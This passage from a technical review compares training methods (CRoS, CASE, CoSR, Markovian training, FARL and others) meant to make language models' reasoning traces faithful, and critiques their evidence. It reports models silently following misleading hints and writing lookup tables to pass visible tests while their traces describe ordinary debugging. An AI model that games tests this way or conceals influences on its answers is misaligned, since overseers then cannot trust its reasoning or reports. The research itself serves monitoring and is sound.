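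reward = [a = a\*] + 0.2 × [the format is right] + 0.3 × ρ

with no ρ term for wrong answers. Suppose the model writes four well-formatted responses to one question. The scores below are invented, and the table leaves out the 0.2 that every response earns for format.

| Response | Answer | F | Outcome reward | Above or below average | With bonus | Above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
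| A | Right | 1.60 | 1 | +0.25 | 1.3 | +0.55 |
| B | Right | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 | 1.0 | +0.25 |
| C | Right | 0.05 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| D | Wrong | 2.40 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |

With the outcome reward alone, GRPO makes A, B and C more likely by the same amount. Adding the bonus doubles the increase for A and makes C slightly less likely, although C is correct.

Response D has the highest F, as expected if the model was unsure of its answer. If wrong responses could also earn the bonus, D would rank first and be only 0.45 below average. On a question where all four responses were wrong, only the bonus would distinguish them, and training would favour the wrong answer that was easiest to change. Restricting the bonus to correct responses prevents this. The bonus is also sized so that the lowest possible reward for a correct response is 0.7 and the highest for a wrong one is 0.2, so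 giving up correctness to make the answer depend more on the trace never increases the reward.

When all four responses are right, they get the same outcome reward, so GRPO learns only from the bonus. The total rewards are then 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7. The standard form of GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread within the group, which makes these small differences count about as much as the difference between right and wrong does on a harder question. The bonuses depend only on how the traces rank by F, so four traces with nearly identical scores still get the full range of bonuses, even if two random shuffles produced the differences by chance.

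### What CRoS changed

Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on 12,000 puzzles of two kinds, one about relationships between people and one about filling in a grid of numbers. They tested it on five kinds of logic and number puzzles that it hadn't seen in training. The baselines were the outcome reward alone and four other bonuses for correct responses:

- Early answering: the share of cut-off points at which the answer differs from the final one.
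- Added mistakes: the share of inserted errors that change the answer.
- Causal importance (CIR): how far the answer's probability moves when the program cuts the trace at ten points.
- Sufficiency (SR): whether a frozen model gives the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and question together.

The last two come from *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. In the table, "cue acknowledged" is the share of traces that mention a misleading cue after it has changed a correct answer, and "sycophancy" measures how readily the model follows such cues.

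| Training | Accuracy, 100 questions per puzzle type | Accuracy, 500 questions per puzzle type | Cue acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 35.9% | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| Outcome reward | 41.8% | 43.6% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Early answering | 34.2% | 34.3% | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| CIR | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| Added mistakes | 43.0% | 41.9% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| SR | 43.8% | 40.6% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
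| CRoS | 46.8% | 44.9% | 34.0% | 21.8% |

CRoS's main claimed result is a three-point lead over SR, the strongest baseline in the first column. With five times as many questions, the strongest baseline is the outcome reward, and CRoS leads it by only 1.3 points, which is about the size of the sampling error. CRoS still came first in most of the other comparisons at the default difficulty. It led the outcome reward by 2.0 points on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, by 5.8 after training on the number grids alone, and by 0.2 after training on five types of games. CRoS seems likely to improve accuracy slightly, though it tied with the outcome reward at 34.5% on new puzzles of the two kinds used for training.

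The two bonuses based on truncating the trace, early answering and CIR, did badly because they led the model to write short traces that mostly didn't derive the answer. Traces averaged 1,890 tokens under the outcome reward, but 350 under early answering and 316 under CIR, and fewer than a third of these shorter traces explicitly derived the answer. When a model writes little of use, its answer is close to a guess and changes easily. Traces under CRoS stayed long, at 1,762 tokens, and 74% of them derived the answer.

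Yu and colleagues argue that shuffling is a cleaner test because every line stays in the trace. As evidence, they inserted a sentence revealing the answer, varied its position in the trace, and checked how much each score changed. CRoS ranged only from 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for added mistakes and 0.25 to 0.68 for early answering. But CRoS is a difference in log-probability and the other two count changed answers, so the widths of these ranges aren't directly comparable. Relative to its lowest value, CRoS varied more than the score for added mistakes (about 70% compared with 50%).

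Shuffling also misses some kinds of dependence, because it only tests whether the order of the steps matters. A trace that lists three separate clues and then draws a conclusion may be essential to the answer even though the clues could come in any order. CRoS favours chains in which each line depends on the one before it. And since the frozen copy computes F, the bonus rewards traces that the old model would depend on. It doesn't check whether the model in training still uses its traces the same way.

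The rise in acknowledged cues is the strongest result for faithfulness, particularly since the bonus doesn't directly reward disclosure, as some other rewards do. The rise also appeared under a stricter test that requires an explicit mention of where the cue came from, with 26.0% for CRoS and 13.3% for the outcome reward. But the CRoS model also followed cues about twice as often as the untrained one. If the last two columns of the table cover comparable questions, multiplying them out implies that the model silently followed a cue in roughly 8% of cases without training, 11% with the outcome reward and 14% with CRoS. By this estimate, a person reading the traces would miss more cues after CRoS than before it.

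The model also refused fewer questions that have no answer: 4.0% of a set of impossible problems, down from 11.3% before training. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model which relies more on its trace will give whatever answer the trace produces, and they think this may be an inherent drawback of rewarding dependence.

A second model also judged whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was sound. Under CRoS, 19.4% of single responses had both a correct answer and sound reasoning, compared with 18.8% under the outcome reward. CRoS produced slightly more correct answers, but the share of them with sound reasoning was about 42% under both rewards.

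### Cutting the reasoning short

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested a bonus of this kind in August 2026 on a decision with only two options. An assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The data contain about 173,000 such points from some 16,000 synthetic conversations, and speaking is right at about 13% of them. The model was Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a trace. The reward is

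reward = [decision is correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where dep is 1 if the complete trace and a shortened one lead to different decisions, and 0 otherwise. A wrong decision earns 0, a correct one earns 1, and a correct one that needed the full trace earns 1.3.

With only two options, if the full trace leads to the correct decision and the shortened one leads to a different decision, the shortened trace's decision is wrong. The bonus therefore goes to traces whose later part changed a wrong decision to the correct one. If a wrong decision has dep = 1, the later part changed a correct decision to a wrong one, and multiplying by zero ensures that the trace earns nothing. But the model also loses the bonus if it reaches the correct decision early, so it could gain by delaying its conclusion or padding the start of the trace.

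The bonus had no measurable benefit. Mendi and Bent scored decisions by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights speaking and staying silent equally. The untrained model scored 0.536, and the model trained for accuracy alone scored 0.520. The model scored 0.549 when trained with a bonus that compared the full trace with an empty one, and 0.500 with a bonus that cut the trace partway. Mendi and Bent treat all these differences as noise. The same model trained to decide without any trace did better, at 0.620.

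To measure dependence, they compared two kinds of damage. Cutting the untrained model's trace in half changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing the trace with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. If damaged reasoning of any sort pushes the model towards different decisions, a change after cutting doesn't prove that the missing words mattered. The better measure is the gap between the two:

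dependence gap = share changed by filler − share changed by cutting

A positive gap means that the remaining half of the trace kept the model closer to its original decision than filler did. The untrained model's gap was 12.6 points, and all six training runs ended lower. The three runs with the accuracy reward ended at 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 (average 2.9), and the three with the bonus ended at 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 (average 8.4). The bonus may have preserved some of the dependence that training would otherwise have reduced, but three runs each are too few to tell.

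Mendi and Bent attribute the failure to the reward. It uses the raw effect of cutting the reasoning, which mostly reflects the disruption, so a model can earn the bonus by needing some reasoning to be present without relying on its content. They propose a reward that subtracts the effect of filler. GRPO also limited the training, because all the responses in about 15 of every 16 groups earned the same reward and so provided no training signal. The bonus can create differences within a group whose decisions are all correct, but in a group that is confidently wrong, every response still earns 0. Sampling more varied responses reduced the uninformative groups to about 3 in 16 but didn't improve results.

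Identical runs gave different results, so differences reported in the other experiments may partly reflect variation between training runs. The CRoS tables give a single figure for each method, with no margin for this variation.

### Dropping a step

In March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, proposed Contrastive Step Reinforcement (CoSR). During reinforcement learning, a program removes a random step from the trace, rewards the model if the answer changes and penalises it if the answer stays the same. The paper describes this reward only in words. One way to write it is

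step reward = +c if a changes when step i is missing, −c if it does not

where c is a size that the paper doesn't give. The description doesn't restrict the reward to correct answers either, so CoSR may encourage the easily dislodged guesses that CRoS and Why2Speak exclude.

The only training experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 200 GSM8K problems. It compared five methods, including CSR and FARL. FARL is meant to stop a model from recalling answers instead of reasoning. LC-CoSR is CoSR with an added safety constraint.

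| Method | Average reward | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with correctness only | −0.343 | 1.5 |
| CSR | −0.343 | 6.9 |
| FARL | −0.331 | 4.5 |
| CoSR | −0.141 | 4.8 |
| LC-CoSR | −0.129 | 5.2 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that rewarding steps directly works far better than the alternatives. The table can't support this conclusion because it doesn't report accuracy or faithfulness after training. The caption describes average reward as a measure of task performance, but if each method's average includes its own bonuses and penalties, CoSR may score higher only because its reward has different terms. The version of CSR in this test also removed whole steps instead of swapping operators, so its result is little evidence about the original method. Basu and Chakraborty call the results preliminary and say someone still needs to measure faithfulness after training.

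### A bound that every model satisfies

The constraint in LC-CoSR responds to the finding by Han and colleagues that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. It uses the average effect of removing a step:

V = average of KL(p(a | q, t) ‖ p(a | q, t without step i))

If an update would push V below a chosen floor, the program adjusts the update to keep V above it. Basu and Chakraborty call this a formal safety certificate, under which faithfulness is "provably preserved during training". They set the floor at −0.05 and report that V stayed at 0.0000035 over 50 training steps, so the program never had to adjust an update.

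KL divergence can't be negative, so no model could fall below that floor. Even a model that ignores its trace completely passes, with V = 0. The constraint could never have been active, so the absence of interventions is no evidence that CoSR preserves anything.

The reported value is more informative than the bound, and it suggests the opposite conclusion. By Pinsker's inequality, an average KL divergence of 0.0000035 means that removing a step changed the probability of any given answer by at most 0.13 percentage points on average. Taken at face value, this means the model's answers hardly depended on individual steps, which is the problem CoSR is supposed to fix.

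The reported V may not be the quantity the formula describes. In the same paper, removing a step changed the answer about 55% of the time on GSM8K for a group of other small models. Even if removing a step lowered the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 in only one case in a hundred and had no effect in the rest, V would be about 0.0055, more than a thousand times the reported value. The program may have computed the divergence over the wrong tokens, or this model may be very unusual.

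A useful floor would have to be above zero, for example at the model's value before training. On the questions that the program checks, it could then stop the average effect of a missing step from falling below it. Meeting the floor still wouldn't show that the answer changes in the right direction, or that the model remains accurate.

### Steps that help but aren't needed

Suppose a model solves the crayons problem and then checks that 12 + 8 = 20. Removing the check leaves the answer at 12. Removing the subtraction may also leave it at 12, because the check contains the same number. CoSR would penalise the model in both cases, even though checking will catch mistakes on other problems.

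FRIT goes further and deletes such steps from its preferred traces. It also discourages recovery from errors. If the model reads a false replacement step, notices the problem and still reaches its original answer, the program labels the original step unimportant and removes it. In the CRoS experiments, the bonus for added mistakes seems to have had a similar effect. With that bonus, 12% of traces showed signs of self-correction, such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18% under the outcome reward. On Countdown, a number puzzle, 31% of steps were trial calculations instead of 80%. CRoS kept this share at 74%, probably because shuffling leaves every attempt in the trace. However, a trace that states its result twice will still tend to rank below one that states it once, because the repetition makes it easier to follow when shuffled.

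A model can depend on its trace as a whole even when no single step matters. Basu and Chakraborty found that Kimi-K2.5, a large open model, solved 96% of GSM8K problems with a trace and 2% without one, yet removing any one sentence changed only about 1% of its answers. A single sentence was enough to recover the answer 91% of the time, which suggests that the 2% understates what the model can do without a full trace. If training rewarded only steps whose removal changes the answer, this model would receive almost no reward, even if it relies heavily on writing something down.

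Redundancy could explain even the lowest scores, though Basu and Chakraborty argue that it can't. They say that if a model has k separate lines of reasoning, removing a step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so at most 1/k of the steps should be necessary. Because removing a step changed 0.1% of GPT-5.4's answers about the sentiment of reviews, they infer that it would need at least 1,000 separate lines of reasoning, which would be absurd. But their inequality sets an upper limit on k, and they read it as a lower limit. Two complete lines of reasoning are enough to bring the share of necessary steps to zero, since either can supply the answer when the other loses a step. The question can serve as one of them, as it did in the pen example.

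Altering several steps at once would help to separate redundant steps from idle ones, and Swaroop and colleagues suggest this as future work. It would show that the subtraction and the check matter together even if neither matters alone. However, the computation needed rises quickly with the number of steps altered together. An eight-step trace has 8 single steps to test but 28 pairs and 56 sets of three, and LIFT already needed about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU to prepare 1,000 training examples by altering one step at a time.

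## Closing the direct route from question to answer

A model that has learned to follow its trace can still read the question while it answers. In the pen example, it could get £8 from either the trace or the question, and training on altered traces doesn't stop it from using the question directly. Four methods are designed to weaken this direct route. CASE hides the question while the model answers, a set of changes to GRPO discourages the model from learning to use the question, Markovian training deletes it, and FARL suppresses memorised answers.

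### Four kinds of training example

CASE, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, combines a training objective with a change to how the model reads its input. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote traces and answers for the training questions. Wang and colleagues kept those with correct answers and made three altered versions of each example. For the pens, the four versions would look like this:

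| Dataset | Question | Trace leads to | Target answer | Text that bears loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | £8 | £8 | Trace and answer |
| Counterfactual trace | Original | £12 | £12 | Answer |
| Misleading question | Original, plus "An MIT professor believes the answer is £12" | £8 | £8 | Answer |
| Empty question | Removed | £8 | £8 | Answer |

The objective adds up the losses with equal weight:

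total loss = −log p(t | q) − log p(a | q, t) − log p(a′ | q, t′) − log p(a | q with cue, t) − log p(a | no question, t)

The first two terms are ordinary SFT. The third is the counterfactual loss that SCOTT and FRODO use, but here the question is identical to the one in the standard example, so the model has no label to exploit. The altered examples have no loss on the trace, because that loss would teach the model to write arguments for wrong answers.

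DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the traces for the misleading-question examples without seeing the cue. The trained model therefore learns to ignore the professor's opinion once it has a sound trace, but it gets no practice at writing a sound trace when the prompt includes that opinion. In the opening physics example, the user's remark could still bias the four sentences about friction. The data also contain no examples with a missing trace, so training does not penalise the model for answering from the question when its trace is no help.

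### The link to mutual information

Mutual information, I(x; y), measures how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about y. It is zero when the two are unrelated. Wang and colleagues want a high I(t; a), so that the trace t predicts the answer a, and a high I(t; a | q), so that it still does when the question q is fixed. They want a low I(a; q | t), so that the question adds little information about the answer once the trace is known. I(a; q | t) is zero under the strict condition p(a | q, t) = p(a | t).

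Nobody can compute these quantities directly for long texts, so the paper proves bounds:

I(t; a) ≥ H(a) + average of log p(a | no question, t)

I(t; a | q) ≥ H(a | q) + average of log p(a | q, t)

I(a; q | t) ≤ average of KL(p(a | q, t) ‖ p(a | q₂, t))

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the trace, and q₂ is another question that could accompany the same trace. Lowering the empty-question loss raises the right-hand side of the first bound, and training on the standard and counterfactual-trace examples raises the right-hand side of the second.

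But these two bounds describe the training data, so training a model doesn't change them. If the pen question always comes with the answer £8, H(a | q) and I(t; a | q) are both zero. Adding the £12 trace equally often raises both to log 2, about 0.69, before training begins. A lower loss means the model's predictions fit the data better. The argument explains why reading the trace helps a model lower its loss, but it doesn't measure how much the trained model relies on the traces it writes.

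The third bound is even looser in practice. It depends on the true answer distributions, which are unknown, so CASE instead trains the model to give the same answer with and without the professor's opinion. This training covers one kind of change to the question, which leaves the facts in the question the same.

### Hiding the question from the answer

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, computes an internal state for every token by mixing in the states of earlier tokens. Attention scores determine how much each earlier token contributes. CASE sets the score between every answer token and every question token to minus infinity in every layer, so the question tokens contribute nothing directly to the answer tokens' states. The mask applies only once the model starts to answer, so the model can still use the question while writing its trace.

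Wang and colleagues prove what this guarantees. If h stands for the internal states of the trace tokens, then under the mask

p(a | q, h) = p(a | h)

This has the same form as the strict condition, with h in place of t. The model computed h while reading the question, so the same words have different internal states after different questions. The state at the word "friction" could encode the user's preference for B and influence the answer, even though the word itself doesn't reveal that preference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and count such information as passing through the trace, but a person who can read only the words can't see it.

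The mask also leaves parts of the input visible. On multiple-choice tasks, the answer tokens can attend to the options, because without them the model couldn't turn its conclusion into a letter. On true/false tasks, the mask covers only 80% of the question's tokens, so that the model can still identify the statement it is judging.

Deleting the question and letting the trained model answer from the trace alone would meet the strict condition more literally. With Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered accuracy only from 94.4% to 93.8% on ARC-Easy and from 86.8% to 85.6% on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, so the words of the trace usually contained enough to reach the answer. Wang and colleagues chose the mask because it did better on most of their faithfulness scores.

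### Results on twelve settings

The experiments cover three models and four benchmarks. The combined faithfulness score is a geometric mean of four measures:

combined score = (filler tokens × early answering × CIE × (1 − CDE))^(1/4)

Swapping the trace gives CIE, and swapping the question gives CDE. The formula subtracts CDE from 1 because a low CDE is good. The table shows results before and after CASE.

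| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: combined | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: combined | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: combined | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.165 → 0.646 | 92.2% → 94.4% | 0.279 → 0.637 | 96.4% → 96.6% | 0.401 → 0.674 | 85.6% → 87.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.297 → 0.650 | 86.2% → 86.8% | 0.332 → 0.611 | 91.8% → 90.8% | 0.467 → 0.688 | 72.8% → 74.8% |
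| StrategyQA | 0.543 → 0.723 | 60.8% → 76.6% | 0.598 → 0.700 | 74.0% → 78.2% | 0.631 → 0.727 | 60.8% → 62.8% |
| LogiQA | 0.563 → 0.700 | 45.0% → 52.8% | 0.542 → 0.708 | 52.0% → 54.6% | 0.692 → 0.759 | 26.0% → 42.8% |

CASE had the highest combined score in all 12 settings, beating the strongest alternative in each by an average of 37%. The alternatives were the untrained model, FRODO and two kinds of fine-tuning on better traces. On StrategyQA, FRODO and both kinds of fine-tuning scored below the untrained model, whichever model they started from. CASE takes 4.55 seconds per question to run, compared with 3.14 for the untrained model and 13.71 for FRODO's pair of models.

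A geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so gains in measures that start near zero dominate it. On ARC-Easy with Llama, the filler-token and early-answering scores began at 0.042 and 0.029. If only those two had improved, the combined score would have risen from 0.165 to about 0.58, most of the way to the 0.646 it actually reached.

### Training or masking

The ablation on ARC-Easy with Llama-3.1-8B separates the two parts of CASE.

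| Version | Accuracy | Filler tokens | Early answering | CIE | CDE | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training alone | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Mask alone | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

An ordinary model with the mask and no special training gets almost all of the improvement. Training alone cut the direct effect by about a third but barely changed the results of the two tests that remove the trace.

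On other models, training alone often made the filler-token score worse. The score fell in 8 of the 12 settings overall, including a drop from 0.542 to 0.044 for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy. The combined score was below the untrained model's in 7 of them. Yet training alone improved both CIE and CDE in all 12. As in the pen example, the trained model probably follows a trace when it has one and answers from the question when dots replace the trace.

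The consistent gains in CIE and CDE are the best evidence that CASE's objective changes the model itself. However, CIE somewhat favors CASE, because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the altered traces for both training and testing with the same prompt. CDE is more independent of the training data, since its altered questions change the facts, whereas the training examples only add a cue or remove the question.

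### What the mask does to the tests

With the mask on and the trace replaced by dots, the answer tokens can attend only to the options and the dots. A model guessing among four options would change its answer about 75% of the time. The mask-only score of 0.610 is not far below that, so it may mostly reflect that a model with almost no information gives different answers. It is weak evidence about the normal case, where the trace is intact and its internal states may hold much of the question.

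In the filler-token test on StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B changed 99.8% of its answers under CASE and 92.6% without any training, although a model that guesses between two answers should change only about half. The filler dots may have led the model to output something other than "true" or "false", which would count as a change.

The direct effect on StrategyQA went the wrong way for two of the three models:

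| Model | Untrained | Training alone | Mask alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.382 | 0.226 | 0.470 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.198 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.224 | 0.082 | 0.354 | 0.178 |

Adding the mask raised the direct effect (CDE) for every model, with or without training, although a mask that closes the direct route should lower it. Covering more of the question raised it further. As the mask on the trained Llama model grew from nothing to the whole question, CDE rose from 0.226 to 0.650 and the filler-token score rose from 0.326 to 0.950. Wang and colleagues explain that the model's true/false decision becomes unstable when the mask hides what it is judging. This is plausible, but it means that a changed answer under CDE can come from that instability as well as from use of the question.

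The near-zero direct effects on the science questions also need careful interpretation. The definition of CDE leaves open whether the program recomputes the trace's internal states after swapping the question. If it reuses the old ones, the masked model's direct effect is close to zero by design. Even deleting the question left a direct effect of 0.202 on ARC-Easy. Since a model can't respond to a question it never sees, that figure may come from random sampling or changed answer options.

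### Changing what reinforcement learning reinforces

CASE needs its mask every time the model answers. In May 2026, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried to get a similar effect from training alone, so that the finished model can read the question freely but relies on it less. They left GRPO's sampling and rewards as they were. After sampling and scoring responses, GRPO runs them through the model again to work out how to change its parameters, and this is the step they altered, in four different ways:

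- The update mask blocks answer tokens from reading the question during this second run, much as CASE's mask does.
- The gradient mask leaves the run unchanged but prevents training from strengthening the attention between answer and question.
- CoT Gradient lets only the calculations at trace positions change the parameters. The loss on the answer can still reach those positions through attention, so they learn to support the answer.
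- FACT adds a small disturbance to the internal states of the question, chosen to do the most damage, and trains the model to cope with it.

To measure the direct route, Jia and colleagues calculate how strongly a tiny change to each token would affect the loss on the answer. If gᵢ is that sensitivity for token i, then

direct effect = sum of gᵢ over the question / sum of gᵢ over all tokens

necessity = sum of gᵢ over the trace / sum of gᵢ over all tokens

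Suppose the sensitivities add up to 2 for the question, 7 for the trace and 1 for the answer's own tokens. The direct effect is then 0.2 and the necessity 0.7. Because the words of the trace are fixed, the direct effect includes influence that passes through the trace's internal states, a path that CASE's mask leaves open. Both figures also depend on length. If the trace became twice as long and each token stayed equally important, the direct effect would fall to 0.12 and the necessity would rise to 0.82.

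Jia and colleagues checked the gradient measures on two models answering science questions with hints. When the hint had changed the answer, other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order. A measure of necessity based on KL divergence, which compares the answer with and without access to the trace, reversed the order. This is weak evidence for the gradient measures, because a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time.

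### Hints and lookup tables

The first experiment trained Gemma-3-1B on arithmetic problems that included a line such as "A Stanford professor guessed 42". The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model could reach about 75% accuracy just by copying it. Standard GRPO taught the model to follow the hint, but its traces rarely contained the hinted number. All four interventions made the number appear in the trace far more often.

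This measure of disclosure is lenient. When the hint is right, any correct calculation ends in the same number, so the score can rise because the model writes out more of its working. Jia and colleagues therefore also altered the hinted number, either in the question or in the trace, and compared how far the answer's distribution moved:

balance = (shift from trace − shift from question) / (shift from trace + shift from question)

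A positive balance means that the number in the trace had the larger effect. Standard training pushed the balance increasingly below zero. CoT Gradient and the two masks kept it near or above zero, and FACT did so less consistently. CoT Gradient also gave clearly better accuracy when the hint was wrong, so it seems to have reduced reliance on the hint as well as exposing that reliance.

In the second experiment, Gemma-3-4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected outputs. With every training method, nearly all visible tests passed, while the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After standard GRPO, the traces almost never revealed the lookup tables and described ordinary debugging instead. The lookup table often appeared in the trace after training with CoT Gradient, the update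 mask or FACT, but not with the gradient mask. Results for a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma followed the same pattern.

The last experiment is the most demanding, because the training problems contained no hints. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition maths with either standard GRPO or CoT Gradient, then tested it with wrong hints on 1,000 problems. They left out the two attention masks, which use too much memory and computation on long responses. The two versions had similar accuracy without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. As standard training went on, the model disclosed the hint in its traces less and less. With CoT Gradient, the hint still appeared in about 90% of the traces where the model followed it, by the lenient measure, and the rate of explicit acknowledgment held steady.

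CoT Gradient thus moved the influence of a hint into the written reasoning without removing it. Someone monitoring the model can now see that influence, but the method doesn't make the model resist bad hints, a limitation that Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

### Answering from the text alone

Markovian training goes furthest towards the strict condition. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, have the model write a trace with the question in view, then remove the question and make the same model answer from the trace. No internal states carry over, so p(a | q, t) = p(a | t) holds by construction. The reward is

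reward = log p(a\* | t) − log p₀(a\* | t₀)

where p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model and t₀ is the trace that it wrote for the same question. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 after the new trace and 0.2 after the old one, the reward is log 4, about 1.39. Training makes well-rewarded traces more likely and also teaches the model to answer better from them. A KL penalty keeps the traces close to the original model's style.

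Viteri and colleagues compared this with a version of the same training that leaves the question visible.

| Dataset | Before training | Question removed | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |

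Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, with most of the drop on MMLU. The large gains over the untrained model are less informative, because the version with access to the question also made large gains. The starting scores also look low. Wang and colleagues measured 86.2% on ARC-Challenge for an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B before any further training, and Viteri and colleagues used a Llama model of the same size. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to fit a usable reasoning trace into 50 to 150 tokens.

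Damaging the trace reduced accuracy more when the model couldn't see the question. The extra loss was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP and 5.3 on GSM8K, but on addition the loss was slightly smaller without the question. A larger loss is expected when the trace is the only source of information left, so the result confirms that the setup works as designed but provides little evidence about the quality of the reasoning.

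The obvious way for a model to cheat is to work out the answer while reading the question and write it into the trace. Viteri and colleagues argue that a model can't do this on hard problems, because it needs the trace to work out the answer. Their addition example supports this. Before training, the model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total, whereas after training it added them one at a time. The argument is weaker for a science question that the model can answer at once, because a trace that only named the right option would earn a high reward.

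Viteri and colleagues also found that Llama's GSM8K traces became more useful during training to three other models, including the much older and weaker GPT-2. This makes it unlikely that the traces are in a private code, but a trace that states its answer in plain English would help GPT-2 too. They claim only that the trace is sufficient for the answer, and accept that the model might have chosen the answer before writing the trace.

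### Suppressing recall

A model can also go straight from question to answer because it has memorised the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* by fine-tuning models to associate particular questions with wrong answers. The models often gave these planted answers later, and those distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were especially likely to write a reasoning trace that justified them. In one distilled model, the researchers identified the 5% of attention heads that best predicted whether the model would give the planted answer, and restored their activity from before the fine-tuning. This brought back the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads.

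In a GRPO group, correct answers recalled from memory raise the average reward, which shrinks the advantage of responses that reached the answer by reasoning. FARL therefore alternates GRPO with an unlearning step that lowers the probability of the training answers when the model recalls them directly.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained R1-Llama-8B on 1,353 maths and logic questions. To test the model, they planted one wrong answer in its memory and added a cue for a different wrong answer, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is B", to the end of its reasoning trace.

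| Training | Follows the cue in the trace | Follows the planted memory | Accuracy, maths and logic | Accuracy, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| SFT on answers only | 39.2% | 31.1% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| GRPO | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| FARL | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 75.7% |

FARL performed best on every measure, but most of the improvement over the untrained model came from GRPO. Unlearning reduced the influence of the planted memory by a further 2.8 points and that of the cue by a further 6.2. These figures suggest greater resistance to both kinds of interference rather than a shift from memory towards the trace, which would probably have reduced the memory's influence more than the cue's.

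In FARL, the model succeeds by ignoring a line in its own trace, whereas in CASE's tests it succeeds when its answer follows a changed trace. The interventions differ, since an expert's opinion added to a finished argument is a poor reason to abandon it, while a counterfactual trace supports its conclusion throughout. Still, a model that ignored its trace completely would score very well on FARL's cue test and very badly on CIE.

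## Making answers and traces respond properly to changes in the question

In the physics example, the user's remark "I think it's B" changes the model's answer from C to B, but the trace doesn't mention the remark. A developer could train the model to ignore the remark and reason its way to C as before. Alternatively, the developer could let the model keep deferring to the user but train it to disclose this in the trace.

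| Model | Trace, when the user suggests B | Answer | What a reader would expect without the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Friction points to B | B | B |
| Trained to ignore the cue | Friction points to C | C | C |
| Trained to admit the cue | Friction points to C, but the user thinks it's B, so B | B | C |

Without the remark, the model answers C, so of the three traces, only the untrained model's misleads the reader. Which kind of training is better depends on the cue. A black square printed next to option B should not affect the answer, but a remark from the physicist who set the exam is evidence the model should take into account.

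### Training the model to ignore the cue

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, took the first approach with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They recorded the model's trace t and answer a for a plain question q. They then added a remark suggesting a randomly chosen option, and fine-tuned the model to give its original response anyway:

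loss = −log p(t | q with cue) − log p(a | q with cue, t)

This is ordinary SFT with the model's own output as the target, so nobody has to know the right answer or judge the reasoning. The suggested option is sometimes correct, because if it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. Unlike CASE's misleading-question data, which trains only the answer, this loss also trains the model to write a sound trace when the cue is present. However, if the model gets the plain question wrong, it learns to repeat that mistake when the cue is present.

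The training set had 10,000 such examples, half of them without traces, and 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general behaviour. A control model had the same kind of fine-tuning on plain questions. For most biases, the score is

biased reasoning rate = share choosing a given wrong option with the cue − share choosing it without

For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, the score is instead the share of answers that change. Training used only the suggested-answer cue, and the test questions came from different datasets.

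| Bias | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square next to an option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
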